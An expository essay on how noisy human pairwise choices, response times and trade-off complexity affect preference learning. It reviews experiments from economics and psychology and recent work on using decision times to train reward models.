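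Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the label is itself a measure of utility difference. The expected values of the two lotteries differ by 15 to 60 tokens in the pairs labelled "easy" and by at most 7.25 in the hard pairs. Agranov and Ortoleva had also used a pilot experiment to choose the hard questions, selecting ones that people answered slowly and in both ways, as one would expect of near ties. A regression that includes both the label and the difference therefore cannot separate their effects properly. The Zurich experiment reused seven of the pairs and added 30 new ones, most with intermediate differences. Utility difference predicted consistency across the whole set.

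This explains much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. In the Zurich data for the seven reused pairs, the estimated utility difference accounts for 8% of the variation in consistency. The share rises to 25% when the regression also includes labels for the hard pairs and for a pair in which one lottery always pays more. Overlap between the predictors makes their separate effects hard to interpret, but for the share to rise this much, the labels must contain information that the estimated difference misses. The relationship may be curved, the estimates may be poor, or something besides the utility difference may make a choice hard.

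The Los Angeles questions point to the last of these. No students switched between a certain 98 tokens and a certain 103, but 45% switched on a hard question whose lotteries differed by a similar amount, 5.5 tokens in expected value. The logit model has no term for how easy it is to see that 103 is more than 98.

### Giving the respondent a known target

A researcher can avoid estimating utilities by telling people what to look for. In the human test in *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), five people watched a reference video of a four-legged robot walking with a particular body height and tilt. They chose which of two other videos was closer to the reference, or answered "Can't decide". Everyone judged the same 105 pairs, each in a different random order.

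Kadokawa and colleagues gave each movement an error score based on how far its height and tilt were from the target. The distance between two movements was the difference between their scores. At the smallest distances, participants could not decide in about 60% of cases, while beyond a distance of 0.4 they always could. A distance that large separates, for example, a movement that matches the target from one that is 16 cm too high and tilted by 4 degrees.

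When participants chose an option, they were right more than 80% of the time at every distance, and always right beyond 0.3. This makes near ties look easier than they are, because participants could decline to answer the hardest questions. At the smallest distances, participants could not decide 60% of the time. If they had been forced to guess in those cases, they would have been right half of the time. With the other 40% of answers right 80% of the time, overall accuracy would have been 62%.

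The test has an answer key, but it measures perception and judgement rather than preference. A user may see that one robot walks lower than another and still not know which they like. The key is also not entirely objective, because participants had to consider both height and tilt but could decide how much each mattered. The error score weighted the two equally after rescaling, so some of the supposed errors may have been correct by the participant's own weights. With only five participants, the value of 0.4 is a rough guide at best.

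People can be unable to answer a question even when they know the categories well. In 1992, Lang and Baum described an attempt to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, in which an algorithm generated images and people labelled them. The algorithm looked for the boundary between two digits, so a typical image was a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7. The attempt failed because people could not reliably label images that were not clearly any digit.

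### The price of repetition

If people make many errors on a near tie, the learner could ask the question repeatedly and go with the majority. The number of answers this takes follows from the logit model. For β = 1 and a small utility difference d, each answer is right with probability of about 1/2 + d/4. Among n independent answers, the share of correct ones has this same average and a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). The majority is right whenever the share is above one half. For this to happen 95% of the time, the average has to be 1.645 standard deviations above one half:

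d/4 = 1.645/(2√n), which gives n ≈ 10.8/d²

| Utility difference d | Chance that one answer is right | Chance that two answers differ | Answers needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 49.9% | about 1,080 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 49.5% | about 270 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 47% | about 43 |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 11 |
| 2 | 88% | 21% | 3 |
| 3 | 95% | 9% | 1 |

Participants in the robot test took about seven seconds per answer, so 1,080 answers to one question would take 2.1 hours at that rate. The earlier example with weights of +1 and −1 took about 540 answers on average at the same difference, because the learner could stop as soon as it reached 95% confidence. For other values of β, the formula becomes 10.8/(βd)², so doubling the respondent's reliability, β, cuts the number of answers needed to a quarter.

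Repeating a question is therefore practical when the options differ by 1 or 2, because a few more answers correct most errors. Near a tie, repetition takes many more answers, and the errors it corrects would leave the respondent only slightly worse off.

### Are repeated answers independent?

The calculation assumes that each answer is an independent draw from the noise model. Agranov and Ortoleva tested a rival explanation, in which people switch on purpose because they prefer a mixture of the two options to committing to one. After the spaced questions, their students answered seven of the ten questions again, three times in a row, knowing in advance that each would be repeated. The researchers paid for only one decision, chosen at random from the two sets of repeated questions, so the students could not diversify their payoffs by switching.

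Even so, 71% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. Agranov and Ortoleva argue that a person's mood or information hardly changes between one question and the next, and that someone who has just worked out which lottery is better has no reason to do so again. They conclude that most of the switching was deliberate. Of the students who reported switching, 79% said they did so on purpose, typically to hedge or diversify. In the earlier set, 29% of all the students also paid a token worth five cents at least once to have a computer toss a coin for them.

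Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when the opportunity is obvious, but argue that switching between consecutive repeats need not be deliberate. If the brain's valuation of an option is noisy, a person may choose differently when looking at the same lotteries again. The switching rates are compatible with this. On the four hard questions, an average of 46% of students switched when the repeats were far apart and 41% when they were consecutive. Announcing the repeats may also have suggested to students that the researchers expected varied answers.

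The Zurich experiment tested the two explanations against each other. After the repeated choices, the students saw all 37 pairs again and could choose a mixture by selecting an urn with four balls, each of which stood for one of the two lotteries. For example, an urn with three balls for the first lottery gave a 75% chance of getting it. A student who had been trying to produce that mixture in the earlier part would have picked the first lottery in three of the four repeats. The students chose a mixed urn in 25% of cases, but the urn's proportions matched their earlier choices in only 15% of these 945 cases.

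Even someone who drew an imaginary ball before each answer would match the urn's proportions exactly in only about 41% of cases, but that is still far more than 15%. In 61% of the 945 cases, the student had picked the same lottery all four times, whereas imaginary draws would produce this only 25% of the time. When students had switched between repeats, they chose a mixed urn in only about half of the cases.

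In two further experiments, participants could openly randomise by letting a coin toss decide. In one, the toss was free, and participants used it more often when the researchers halved all the payoffs, which brings the lotteries closer together in value. In the other, the toss sometimes cost money. When it did, participants used it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 never paid for it. Deliberate randomising may well explain part of the switching when people know that a question will be repeated, but it seems to explain little when the repeats are unannounced and far apart.

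If someone deliberately chooses each of two options half the time, a learner that takes majority votes will never find a stable majority, however often it asks. The lack of a majority does not mean that the options are equally good. The learner can reduce this problem by spacing out the repeated questions and not saying that they are repeats.

Separating the repeats does not guarantee independent errors, because a person can make the same error every time. A participant who misunderstands "years on the waiting list" may favour the wrong patient in every session and still look consistent. People may also remember an earlier answer and stick to it. Suppose that any two answers to the same question therefore have a correlation of 0.1. Even thousands of answers would then reduce the noise no more than ten independent ones. At a utility difference of 0.1, the majority would be right only about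 56% of the time, and no number of repeats would raise this to 95%.

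## Response times near a tie and what they reveal

Asking someone to choose between two nearly tied options hundreds of times is an inefficient way to learn which is better. A computer can also record how long each answer takes, with no extra effort from the respondent. If people hesitate over near ties and answer quickly when one option is clearly better, response times indicate the size of the utility difference, which a single choice does not.

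### Choosing as accumulating evidence

The standard model of this hesitation is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists first used for judgements about stimuli of measurable strength. Suppose a respondent compares A and B, and A is better by a utility difference v. The model has three steps:

- The respondent's evidence starts at zero. Positive values favour A and negative values favour B.
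- In each short interval of dt seconds, the evidence changes by v·dt plus a random amount with mean zero and variance dt.
- The respondent picks A when the evidence reaches +a, or B when it reaches −a.

The number *a* measures caution, because a respondent with a higher *a* waits for more evidence. The random part has a standard deviation of 1 after one second. If *v* is 0.1, the evidence moves on average only 0.1 towards A in that second, so which limit it reaches first depends largely on chance.

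Two averages give the model's predictions. The quantity exp(−2v × evidence) starts at 1 and keeps that average throughout, because the drift lowers it exactly as much as the noise raises it. If p is the chance of ending at +a, then p·exp(−2av) + (1 − p)·exp(2av) = 1, and solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

The average final evidence is a(2p − 1), and it must also equal v times the mean decision time. Since 2p − 1 equals tanh(av), a curve that runs from −1 to 1,

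mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

At an exact tie this becomes a².

| Utility difference v | Picks the better option (a = 1) | Mean decision time (a = 1) | Picks the better option (a = 2) | Mean decision time (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 s | 60% | 3.95 s |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s | 98% | 1.93 s |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.33 s | 99.999% | 0.67 s |

The formula for p is the logit model with β = 2a, so a researcher who ignores the times has the same noise model as in the earlier sections, whose examples with β = 1 correspond to a = 0.5. But β now depends on how long the respondent is willing to deliberate. Doubling a makes the answers more reliable but nearly quadruples the time spent on a near tie.

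### How long people take near a tie

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, cite Moffatt's *Stochastic Choice and the Allocation of Cognitive Effort* (2005), among others, for the laboratory finding that faster answers often indicate stronger preferences. But they also cite it for the finding that a person's general speed and the complexity of the task affect response times.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, fitted the drift-diffusion model to three existing experiments on food choices. In one, 39 people each made 49 to 100 choices between two snacks. The average fitted caution was 1.335, and the average non-decision time, which covers perceiving the options and other steps outside the decision itself, was 0.64 seconds. For someone with these values, the model implies a response time of 2.4 seconds at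 an exact tie, 2.0 seconds on a question they would answer correctly 88% of the time, and 1.2 seconds on one they would answer correctly 99.7% of the time. Because the model assumes that people respond more slowly near a tie, these figures show the likely size of the effect but do not test it.

If caution is constant, people spend the most time on the choices where deliberating benefits them least. With a = 1 and v = 0.1, deliberating takes a second and raises expected utility by 0.005 compared with tossing a coin. When v is 3, it takes a third of a second and raises expected utility by 1.5. The gain per second is v²/(2a), which falls to zero at a tie.

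A respondent who knew v in advance would toss a coin over near ties, but respondents deliberate to work out v. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) therefore model a person who is initially unsure of both utilities and loses a fixed amount of utility for every further moment of thought. If much time has passed without a clear winner, the options are probably close, and more thought is hardly worthwhile. The person has reason to settle for less evidence as time goes on, so the limits ±a move towards zero.

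Slow answers can be less accurate even when the question stays the same, because the limit can fall during the decision. Accuracy at a given time rises, stays constant or falls along with the limit, a result summarised in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025). If v is 1 and the limit falls from 1 to 0.5 during the decision, an early answer is right 88% of the time and a late one 73%. With a constant limit, slow and fast answers to the same question are equally accurate.

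Slow answers are also less accurate in any dataset that mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose half of the questions have v = 0.1 and half have v = 3, with a constant limit of 1. Answers that take more than a second are right 56% of the time, and faster ones 82%, because nearly all the slow answers come from near ties. A researcher who sees only the pooled data cannot tell whether the gap comes from the mix of questions or from a falling limit.

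### From time to strength of preference

Code a choice as +1 for A and −1 for B. The average final evidence is then a times the mean choice, and it also equals v times the mean decision time. Rearranging gives

mean choice / mean decision time = v/a

We can measure both averages on the left. If two people always pick A, but one takes a third of a second and the other a full second, their ratios are 3 and 1. The first has the stronger preference if both are equally cautious.

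Combining this ratio with the choice probabilities also separates strength of preference (v) from caution (a), which choices alone cannot do. Suppose two people each pick the better option 88% of the time, so that av = 1 for both. One takes 0.76 seconds on average, so v/a = 1, which makes v = 1 and a = 1. The other takes 3.05 seconds, so v/a = 0.25, which makes v = 0.5 and a = 2. The second person has a weaker preference but is more cautious. This calculation still assumes that the noise in the evidence is the same for both people.

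Comparing the Fisher information with and without response times shows when they are worth recording. For a choice c made at time t, the derivative of the log probability density with respect to v is ac − vt. This is the random part of the evidence at the moment of decision, and its variance grows by 1 per second. The Fisher information about v is the average square of this quantity, so it equals the mean decision time. For choices alone, the information is 4a²p(1 − p).

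| Utility difference v (a = 1) | Information from the choice alone | Information from choice and time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.33 | 34 |

Response times add almost no information to the choices near a tie, but they provide most of the information on easy questions, because the choices hardly vary. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every recommended product. A customer who skips a product instantly probably likes it less than one who hesitates.

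This changes the earlier conclusion about measuring a single weight, where the information from choices alone peaked at a feature contrast of 2.4. If the learner also uses decision times and knows the respondent's caution, the information rises from 0.44 to 1.0 at that contrast and from 0.09 to 3.0 at a contrast of 6, so it keeps growing with the contrast. At a contrast of 0.1 it is 0.0025 either way. Under the drift-diffusion model, then, a learner with a clock no longer has to give up easy questions to get informative ones. (Per second of decision time, all questions are equally informative about v, which matters for selection rules that count seconds.)

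### Finding the best option in limited time

Li and colleagues used the ratio in a bandit problem, in which a learner tries to identify the best of several options on a limited budget. Their budget was the respondent's total time, so slower answers meant fewer questions. At the end of each phase, the learner estimated the weights and dropped the options with the lowest estimated utilities. To estimate the weights, it divided each question's mean choice by its mean time and fitted a linear regression to these ratios.

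Li and colleagues compared this estimator with logistic regression on choices alone. They also tested a design that used choices alone but favoured questions it estimated to be near ties, where choices are most informative about v. They built one test problem for each participant in the three food experiments (42, 31 and 39 people) and ran each problem 300 times per method and budget.

Using decision times consistently made the learner less likely to pick the wrong option. The design that looked for near ties did worst of the three. Its near ties were only guesses based on earlier estimates, and those questions used more of the time budget. In a separate test with 50 questions, no time limit and near ties known exactly, this design beat the ordinary choice-only method when preferences were moderately strong, but the estimator that used decision times did better still.

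Li and colleagues simulated the answers to the learner's questions rather than collecting them from participants. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person's data from earlier food experiments, then generated both choices and response times from it. The simulations therefore used realistic values for caution and preferences, but they could not show how well the estimator works when people depart from the model it relies on.

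### Estimators for questions asked once

Dividing averages for each question requires several answers to it. Datasets for training AI models often contain just one answer per comparison, so a learner has to combine information across different questions. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, do this by first making rough estimates of the utility difference, r̃, and of the mean decision time, t̃, for every question. With a = 1, they then choose the final utility difference r to minimise the average square of

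choice − r̃ × (observed time) − t̃ × (r − r̃)

An error in t̃ is multiplied by the gap between r and r̃ before it affects the result, so if both rough estimates are off by about 10%, the resulting error is on the order of 1%. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal. A simpler loss that multiplies r directly by t̃ passes on the full 10% error in t̃.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of choice-only estimates grows exponentially with the size of the utilities, while the error of their estimates, which also use response times, grows only polynomially. The information formulas follow the same pattern: using times multiplies the information by 34 at v = 3 and by about 6,800 at v = 6. Their guarantee also improves on the one from Li and colleagues, which depends on the shortest mean decision time among all the questions and is therefore weakened by a single very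 easy question.

All the response times in the experiments were simulated. One test used images and prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images generated from text prompts, but an existing scoring model supplied the "true" utilities, and the drift-diffusion model generated choices and response times from them. The new estimator had lower errors than both choice-only training and the simpler loss, as one would expect if the theory is right and the data follow its assumptions.

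Echenique, Fallah and Jordan do without rough estimates. For a choice z (+1 or −1) made in time t, they minimise the average of t·g²/2 − z·g, where g is the model's value for v/a. For a single question, the minimising g is the mean choice divided by the mean time. Under the drift-diffusion model with constant a, this method picks the most probable weights given the choices and times. When g is a weighted sum of features, a single matrix formula gives the weights. They prove an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This must be a bound on the squared error, because each answer gives limited information, so the typical error still shrinks only as 1/√n.

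Echenique, Fallah and Jordan applied their method to real response times from an experiment by Amasino and colleagues (2019), in which people chose between a smaller sum today and $10 after a delay of between one day and one year. They fitted each person's preferences to 100 choices and predicted another 40, with an average error rate of 6%. The model with response times predicted choices better than one trained on choices alone, and it estimated that people were more patient.

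They also report that 95% of observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. If this is the model's own standard deviation, the result is less impressive than it sounds, because real times vary less than the model predicts. Only about 80% of times would fall in that band if the model were correct.

### Many people, one answer each

When each answer comes from a different anonymous person, an estimate based on choices can favour the wrong option even with unlimited data. Suppose 70% of people prefer A with a utility difference of v = 1, while 30% strongly prefer B with v = −4. The average difference is −0.5, so B is better on average. But with a = 1, about 62% of answers favour A, and fitting a logit model to them gives an estimated difference of 0.24 in favour of A.

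Dividing the mean choice by the mean time still gives the wrong average, 0.38, because the ratio weights each person by decision time and so gives too little weight to people with strong preferences, who decide quickly. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, instead multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its time, then average the results. They prove that this gives the right average, −0.5 in the example, for any mix of preferences, provided everyone has the same known a. If a is unknown, they estimate it from the fastest answers.

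The weights fall steeply as response time increases. With a = 1, the formula gives a weight of 3 to an answer after 0.25 seconds, 1 after 0.5 seconds, 0.16 after one second, and 0.004 after two seconds. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the quickest answers, which are also the ones most distorted by careless clicks or a small error in the non-decision time.

In simulations, the error of the estimate that used response times kept shrinking as the sample grew, while the choice-only estimate levelled off at the wrong value. Echenique and colleagues also analysed the experiment by Amasino and colleagues, pooling 13,793 choices by 98 people as if they were anonymous. The target was the average of the weights fitted to each person's choices separately. With 5,000 answers, the cosine similarity to this target was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993–0.994 without, or angles of about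 3.6 and 6.5 degrees. This improvement used real human response times, but it was small, and the problem had only two weights.

The method compares how strongly different people feel by treating a faster decision as a stronger preference. If some people simply decide faster than others, their preferences count for more in this average.

### Ranking answers by speed

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues make much weaker assumptions than the full drift-diffusion model. Their method, ResponseRank, assumes only that faster answers tend to indicate larger utility differences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those judged by one annotator. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order.

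Suppose an annotator makes a choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. Let s₁ and s₂ be the model's utility differences for the two comparisons, each measured as the chosen option minus the rejected one. Training increases the probability

exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂)/(exp(s₂) + 1)

This rewards the model for making s₁ larger than s₂. The 1 in each denominator comes from an imaginary last-placed item with a difference of zero. Including this item pushes both values above zero, so that the model's predictions also match the choices. For a group with a single comparison, the expression reduces to the logit model.

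In simulations with annotators of different speeds, ResponseRank matched the choice-only model using 61–83% of the data. It worked whether the drift-diffusion model or another model generated the response times. A regression that treated the times as directly comparable between annotators did worse than a model that ignored them.

The test with real annotators was less successful. The version of ResponseRank that used response times performed poorly on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language models' responses, with four judgements per comparison. The annotators had also rated the strength of their preferences, judged several categories and written justifications. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues suggest that this extra work hid the link between time and preference.

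The method did help when it ranked comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed, raising accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over the choice-only model. Ranking by the annotators' own "slight" or "clear" ratings added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Information about strength of preference can therefore improve a reward model, but for this dataset it had to come from asking several people the same question, which loses the low cost that is the main attraction of response times.

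### Reading, distraction and caution

A learner observes the total response time and has to subtract the non-decision time. Li and colleagues found that skipping this step made little difference to finding the best option. If a constant 0.7 seconds is added to every answer, with a = 1, the ratios for v = 1 and v = 3 become 0.52 and 0.96. The order is still right, so the learner can still find the best option. But a preference three times as strong now looks less than twice as strong, so the result does not extend to measuring strength.

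Reading time is harder to deal with because it varies between questions. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks, non-decision time may depend on the text. Suppose reading two responses takes 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. With a = 1, a near tie takes only 0.67 seconds longer to decide than a question with v = 3, and a researcher would need more than 400 answers of each kind to detect the difference reliably. Echenique and colleagues show how to correct their estimator for a constant non-decision time but leave random variation to future research.

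Distraction can ruin estimates that use response times directly. If someone picks the better option ten times in 3.3 seconds of total decision time, the ratio of choices to seconds is about 3. A one-minute interruption during one of these answers reduces it to 0.16. Li and colleagues mention eye tracking as a way to detect inattention in crowdsourced data. Sorting answers by speed limits the damage, since the interrupted answer only moves to the end of its group.

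People differ widely in caution even in simple laboratory tasks. In the experiment with 42 participants, who chose between gambles on food items, fitted values of the caution parameter a ranged from 0.715 to 2.467. At an exact tie, the least cautious person would take 0.5 seconds on average to decide, and the most cautious would take 6.1. The least cautious person's average would be below two seconds at any utility difference, while the most cautious person would average two seconds only when their preference was clear enough to produce the same choice 99.8% of the time.

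Comparing each person's times only with their own avoids this problem, but requires enough answers from each person and a record of who gave them. The method for anonymous answers has neither. When caution varies between people, its estimate of a approaches the lowest value in the population as the sample grows. If that value is 1, a decision after two seconds gets a weight of 0.004, even if it came from someone with a = 2, for whom the correct weight is 0.5. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separately for groups that are known to differ, for example by task or interface.

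## Difficulty that utility difference does not explain

In both the logit model and the drift-diffusion model, two questions with the same utility difference are equally hard for the same respondent. Suppose £20 of monthly rent is worth one unit of utility to someone looking for a flat. In one question, the flats are identical except that the first costs £20 less a month. In another, the first flat is larger, which is worth £100 a month to the respondent, and quieter, which is worth £130, but it costs £150 more and has a longer commute, which they would pay £60 to avoid. Its net advantage is again £20. With β = 1, the logit model predicts that the respondent picks the better flat 73% of the time in both questions. Yet hardly anyone would pay £20 more for an identical flat, while the second question requires the respondent to value four differences and add them up.

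### Similar options are easier to compare

In *Substitutability and Similarity in Binary Choices*, Tversky and Russo (1969) asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) reports the results for three of the rectangles. Inmates correctly picked the largest one 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape, but only 67% when the shapes differed more. The two smaller rectangles had equal areas, so the difference in area was the same in both cases. To fit both results, the logit model would need a β 2.4 times as large for the similar shapes.

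The results contradict any model in which choice probabilities depend only on the utilities of the two options. In such a model, if A is better than B and B is better than C, respondents must pick A over C more often than they pick A over B or B over C. Tversky and Russo proved that this condition, called strong transitivity, is equivalent to the probabilities depending on utilities alone.

An example attributed to the statistician Leonard Savage shows why the condition is too strict. A child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. The child still cannot choose when a bell is added to the bicycle, although they would immediately prefer a bicycle with a bell to the same bicycle without one.

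Soltani, De Martino and Camerer found the same pattern in 2012 with 21 students at Caltech. For each student, they adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one until the student picked each about half the time. A third lottery was better than the safer one in every respect. Students chose it over the safer lottery 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time.

### Dividing by a distance

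The moderate utility model, which Halff proposed in 1976, allows for this by dividing the utility difference by a distance between the options:

P(respondent picks A over B) = F([U(A) − U(B)] / d(A, B))

F is an increasing curve that equals 50% at zero, such as the logistic curve. The distance d measures how different the options are, and a larger distance brings the probability closer to 50%. If d is the same for every pair and F is the logistic curve, this is the logit model with β = 1/d.

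The distance has to satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This limits which choices the model can explain. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the utility difference between A and C is the sum of the two smaller differences. The ratio of utility difference to distance for A and C is therefore at least a weighted average of the ratios for the other two pairs, so it cannot be lower than both. If respondents pick A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the model implies that they pick A over C more than 60% of the time, whereas strong transitivity would require more than 80%.

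He and Natenzon prove that the converse also holds, so any set of choice probabilities that meets this weaker condition fits the model with some utilities and distances. This generality is a problem for a learner, because choices among a fixed set of options do not determine the distances uniquely. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also proves that the condition alone is too weak for meaningful estimation of the choice probabilities. A learner therefore needs a formula that uses the options' features to calculate the distance between them.

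### Measuring the trade-offs

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose such a formula. They add up the differences in the features, each multiplied by its weight, without letting advantages and disadvantages cancel:

d(A, B) = |w₁(x₁(A) − x₁(B))| + |w₂(x₂(A) − x₂(B))| + …

The ease of a comparison then depends on the utility difference divided by this sum. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good in every feature, and approaches 0 when large advantages almost cancel. The table applies this ratio to three pairs of flats. Each entry is the first flat's advantage in pounds per month.

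| Rent | Size | Noise | Commute | Net advantage | Sum of differences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| −20 | +40 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 0.33 |
| −150 | +100 | +130 | −60 | 20 | 440 | 0.05 |

Other distances are possible, but the straight-line distance has a drawback. Suppose one option is better by 4 units on one feature, and another is better by 2 and 3 units on two features but worse by 1 on a third. Both have a net advantage of 4, but their straight-line distances are 4 and about 3.7, so the model would predict fewer errors for the option with a disadvantage. Shubatt and Yang's sums are 4 and 6, which gives the more plausible prediction of more errors for that option. In their data, models with other distances fitted about as well overall, but their predictions for options without any disadvantage were clearly wrong.

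The formula assumes that respondents can see which option is better on each feature. This is easy when comparing written rents, but a person watching a robot may be unable to tell 4.9 m/s from 5.1 m/s. If that person simply prefers faster movements, the ratio would be 1 even though their answer would be close to a guess. Shubatt and Yang's measure is therefore better suited to written descriptions than to videos of movements.

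### Tests with phone plans, lotteries and delayed payments

Shubatt and Yang's cleanest test used choices between phone plans with two to four kinds of fee. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and could earn a bonus that depended on the money saved. Each question therefore had a right answer, and the researchers knew the exact utility difference. The test used 662 different questions. Each participant answered 50, ten of which appeared twice.

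When one plan came close to being better on every fee, participants changed their answer to a repeated question about 5% of the time. At the lowest ratios, they did so more than four times as often. In linear fits, the error rate rises from 6% at a ratio of 1 to 32% at a ratio near 0, and the response time rises from 12 to 20 seconds. These relationships did not change after controlling for the amount of money at stake, so the questions were not hard simply because the plans were nearly tied.

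The pattern was similar for lotteries and for payments at different dates, with distances adapted to each. In nearly 10,000 lottery questions, participants were inconsistent 16% of the time at the highest ratios and nearly 30% at the lowest. For delayed payments, inconsistency rose from about 5% to about 20%. The researchers had to estimate utilities in these two cases, so low-ratio questions may have been closer to a tie than they seemed. In another set of lottery questions, however, participants had only to judge which lottery paid more on average, so their answers were objectively right or wrong. The fitted error rate was 9% at a ratio of 1 and 40% near 0.

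### Could differences between people explain it?

Data that combine many people's choices can suggest that some comparisons are harder than others even if nobody ever makes a mistake. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment on snacks. Participants picked KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. If everyone had the same utilities, the last figure should be above 84%, so KitKat and Fruit Snacks seem hard to compare. But four groups with fixed preferences would produce exactly these figures:

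- 58% rank KitKat first, M&M's second and Fruit Snacks last.
- 23% rank Fruit Snacks first, KitKat second and M&M's last.
- 16% rank Fruit Snacks first, M&M's second and KitKat last.
- 3% rank KitKat first, Fruit Snacks second and M&M's last.

Si developed a statistical test for this and applied it to the snack data and an experiment on image similarity. In both, differences between people explained the violations of strong transitivity better than differences in difficulty did. The rectangle results might have a similar explanation if some inmates consistently overestimated the area of certain shapes.

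Some choice patterns do point to difficulty. If everyone has a fixed ranking, and 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, then at least 80% must prefer A to C. Differences in taste could not explain a figure of 60%, and Si shows that random errors could not explain it either if they depend only on utilities.

Si's objection is weaker against the other experiments. Soltani and colleagues adjusted the lotteries to each student, and Shubatt and Yang measured whether the same person changed an answer. In the phone-plan test, the researchers also set the utilities themselves.

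### Why the learner overrates hard trade-offs

A learner that uses the logit model would favour the four-feature question about flats. Suppose it has the exact value of rent to the respondent, and estimates of the values of size, noise and commute with a standard error of 20% each. The net advantage is then uncertain by about £35, so the answer can improve the estimates. When only the rent differs, the better flat is already certain, and the answer provides no information about the respondent's preferences.

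The learner may still overestimate how informative the four-feature question is. If the error rates for phone plans also applied to flats, the respondent would pick the better flat 94% of the time when only the rent differs, but 69% of the time when four features differ. A learner that had estimated β from the rent-only question would predict 94% in both cases, and would calculate that the answer to the four-feature question provides 0.56 bits of information. If the respondent's real β is lower by the same factor for all plausible weights, the answer provides only about 0.2 bits. The question is still worth asking, but a simpler one that the learner ranked lower might have been better.

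The formula also removes the benefit of larger trade-offs. Under the logit model, doubling both the extra travel time and the discount in the earlier train example makes the answer four times as informative. In Shubatt and Yang's formula, the same change doubles both the utility difference and the distance, whatever the traveller's weights, so their ratio stays the same and the answer is no more informative. A learner with a narrow posterior therefore could not compensate by asking about more extreme journeys.

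The evidence only partly supports this conclusion. For phone plans, the amount at stake made no measurable difference once the ratio was taken into account. For delayed payments, each extra dollar of estimated value still reduced inconsistency by about one percentage point. Larger trade-offs may therefore make answers somewhat more consistent, though less than the logit model predicts.

### Knowing that one is unsure

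People often notice when a question is hard. *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) uses its title term for a person's own uncertainty about which decision is best for them. In the phone-plan test, participants estimated how likely they were to have chosen wrongly. They knew which questions were harder but underestimated how much harder they were. The fitted estimates rise from 13% for the easiest questions to 25% for the hardest, while the actual error rate rises from 6% to 32%.

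This uncertainty also changes the answers. In experiments on risky choices, beliefs and economic forecasts, Enke and Graeber found that unsure people responded too little to the stated probabilities and gave answers closer to an intermediate value. One explanation is that they fall back on a default, such as 50:50 odds. Someone who gave 70% weight to the stated probability and 30% to this default would treat a 10% chance as 22% and a 90% chance as 78%. Repeating the question would not correct this, because the errors go in the same direction each time. In an earlier version of the research, Enke and Graeber experimentally changed the default and how uncertain people were, which provides evidence that the uncertainty causes the shift.

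A similar shift can make two ways of asking give opposite results. Shubatt and Yang offered 151 people pairs of lotteries such as a 19% chance of $23.50 and a 94% chance of $4.75. Most chose the safer lottery. When participants instead stated how much money each lottery was worth, on average they valued the risky one more. Other participants stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each lottery, and their valuations favoured the safer one. Participants were less sure about risky lotteries than safe ones when valuing them in money, but more sure when valuing them in probabilities. Shubatt and Yang propose that the results differ because a lottery is hard to compare with a list of very different alternatives, so people place it too close to the middle of the list.

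In their model, a single comparison does not have this bias, because the respondent picks the better option more than half the time, however hard the comparison is. This is an argument for asking people to compare options rather than value them. But a learner that offers a traveller the same two trains at a series of discounts is effectively using a price list, and the answers might drift towards the middle of the range. The logit model treats this drift as evidence about the traveller's preferences, because it assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions around the true indifference point.

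### Where the logit model is good enough

The logit model can still predict choices well. Shubatt and Yang compared how much of the variation in choice rates across questions each model explained. The models in the first two columns use logit errors, and those in the second also allow for known departures from standard preferences, such as overweighting small probabilities.

| Type of choice | Logit with standard preferences | Best logit model with non-standard preferences | Shubatt and Yang's model |
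|---|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | 0.1% | 34% | 36% |
| Lotteries | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Delayed payments | 76% | 79% | 89% |

For delayed payments, which differ only in amounts and dates, the simplest logit model explains most of the variation. It fails with phone plans partly because of the questions the researchers chose, since a set with a wider range of utility differences would have contained more variation that the model could explain. The lottery and payment figures also combine different people's choices, so Si's objection could apply to them.

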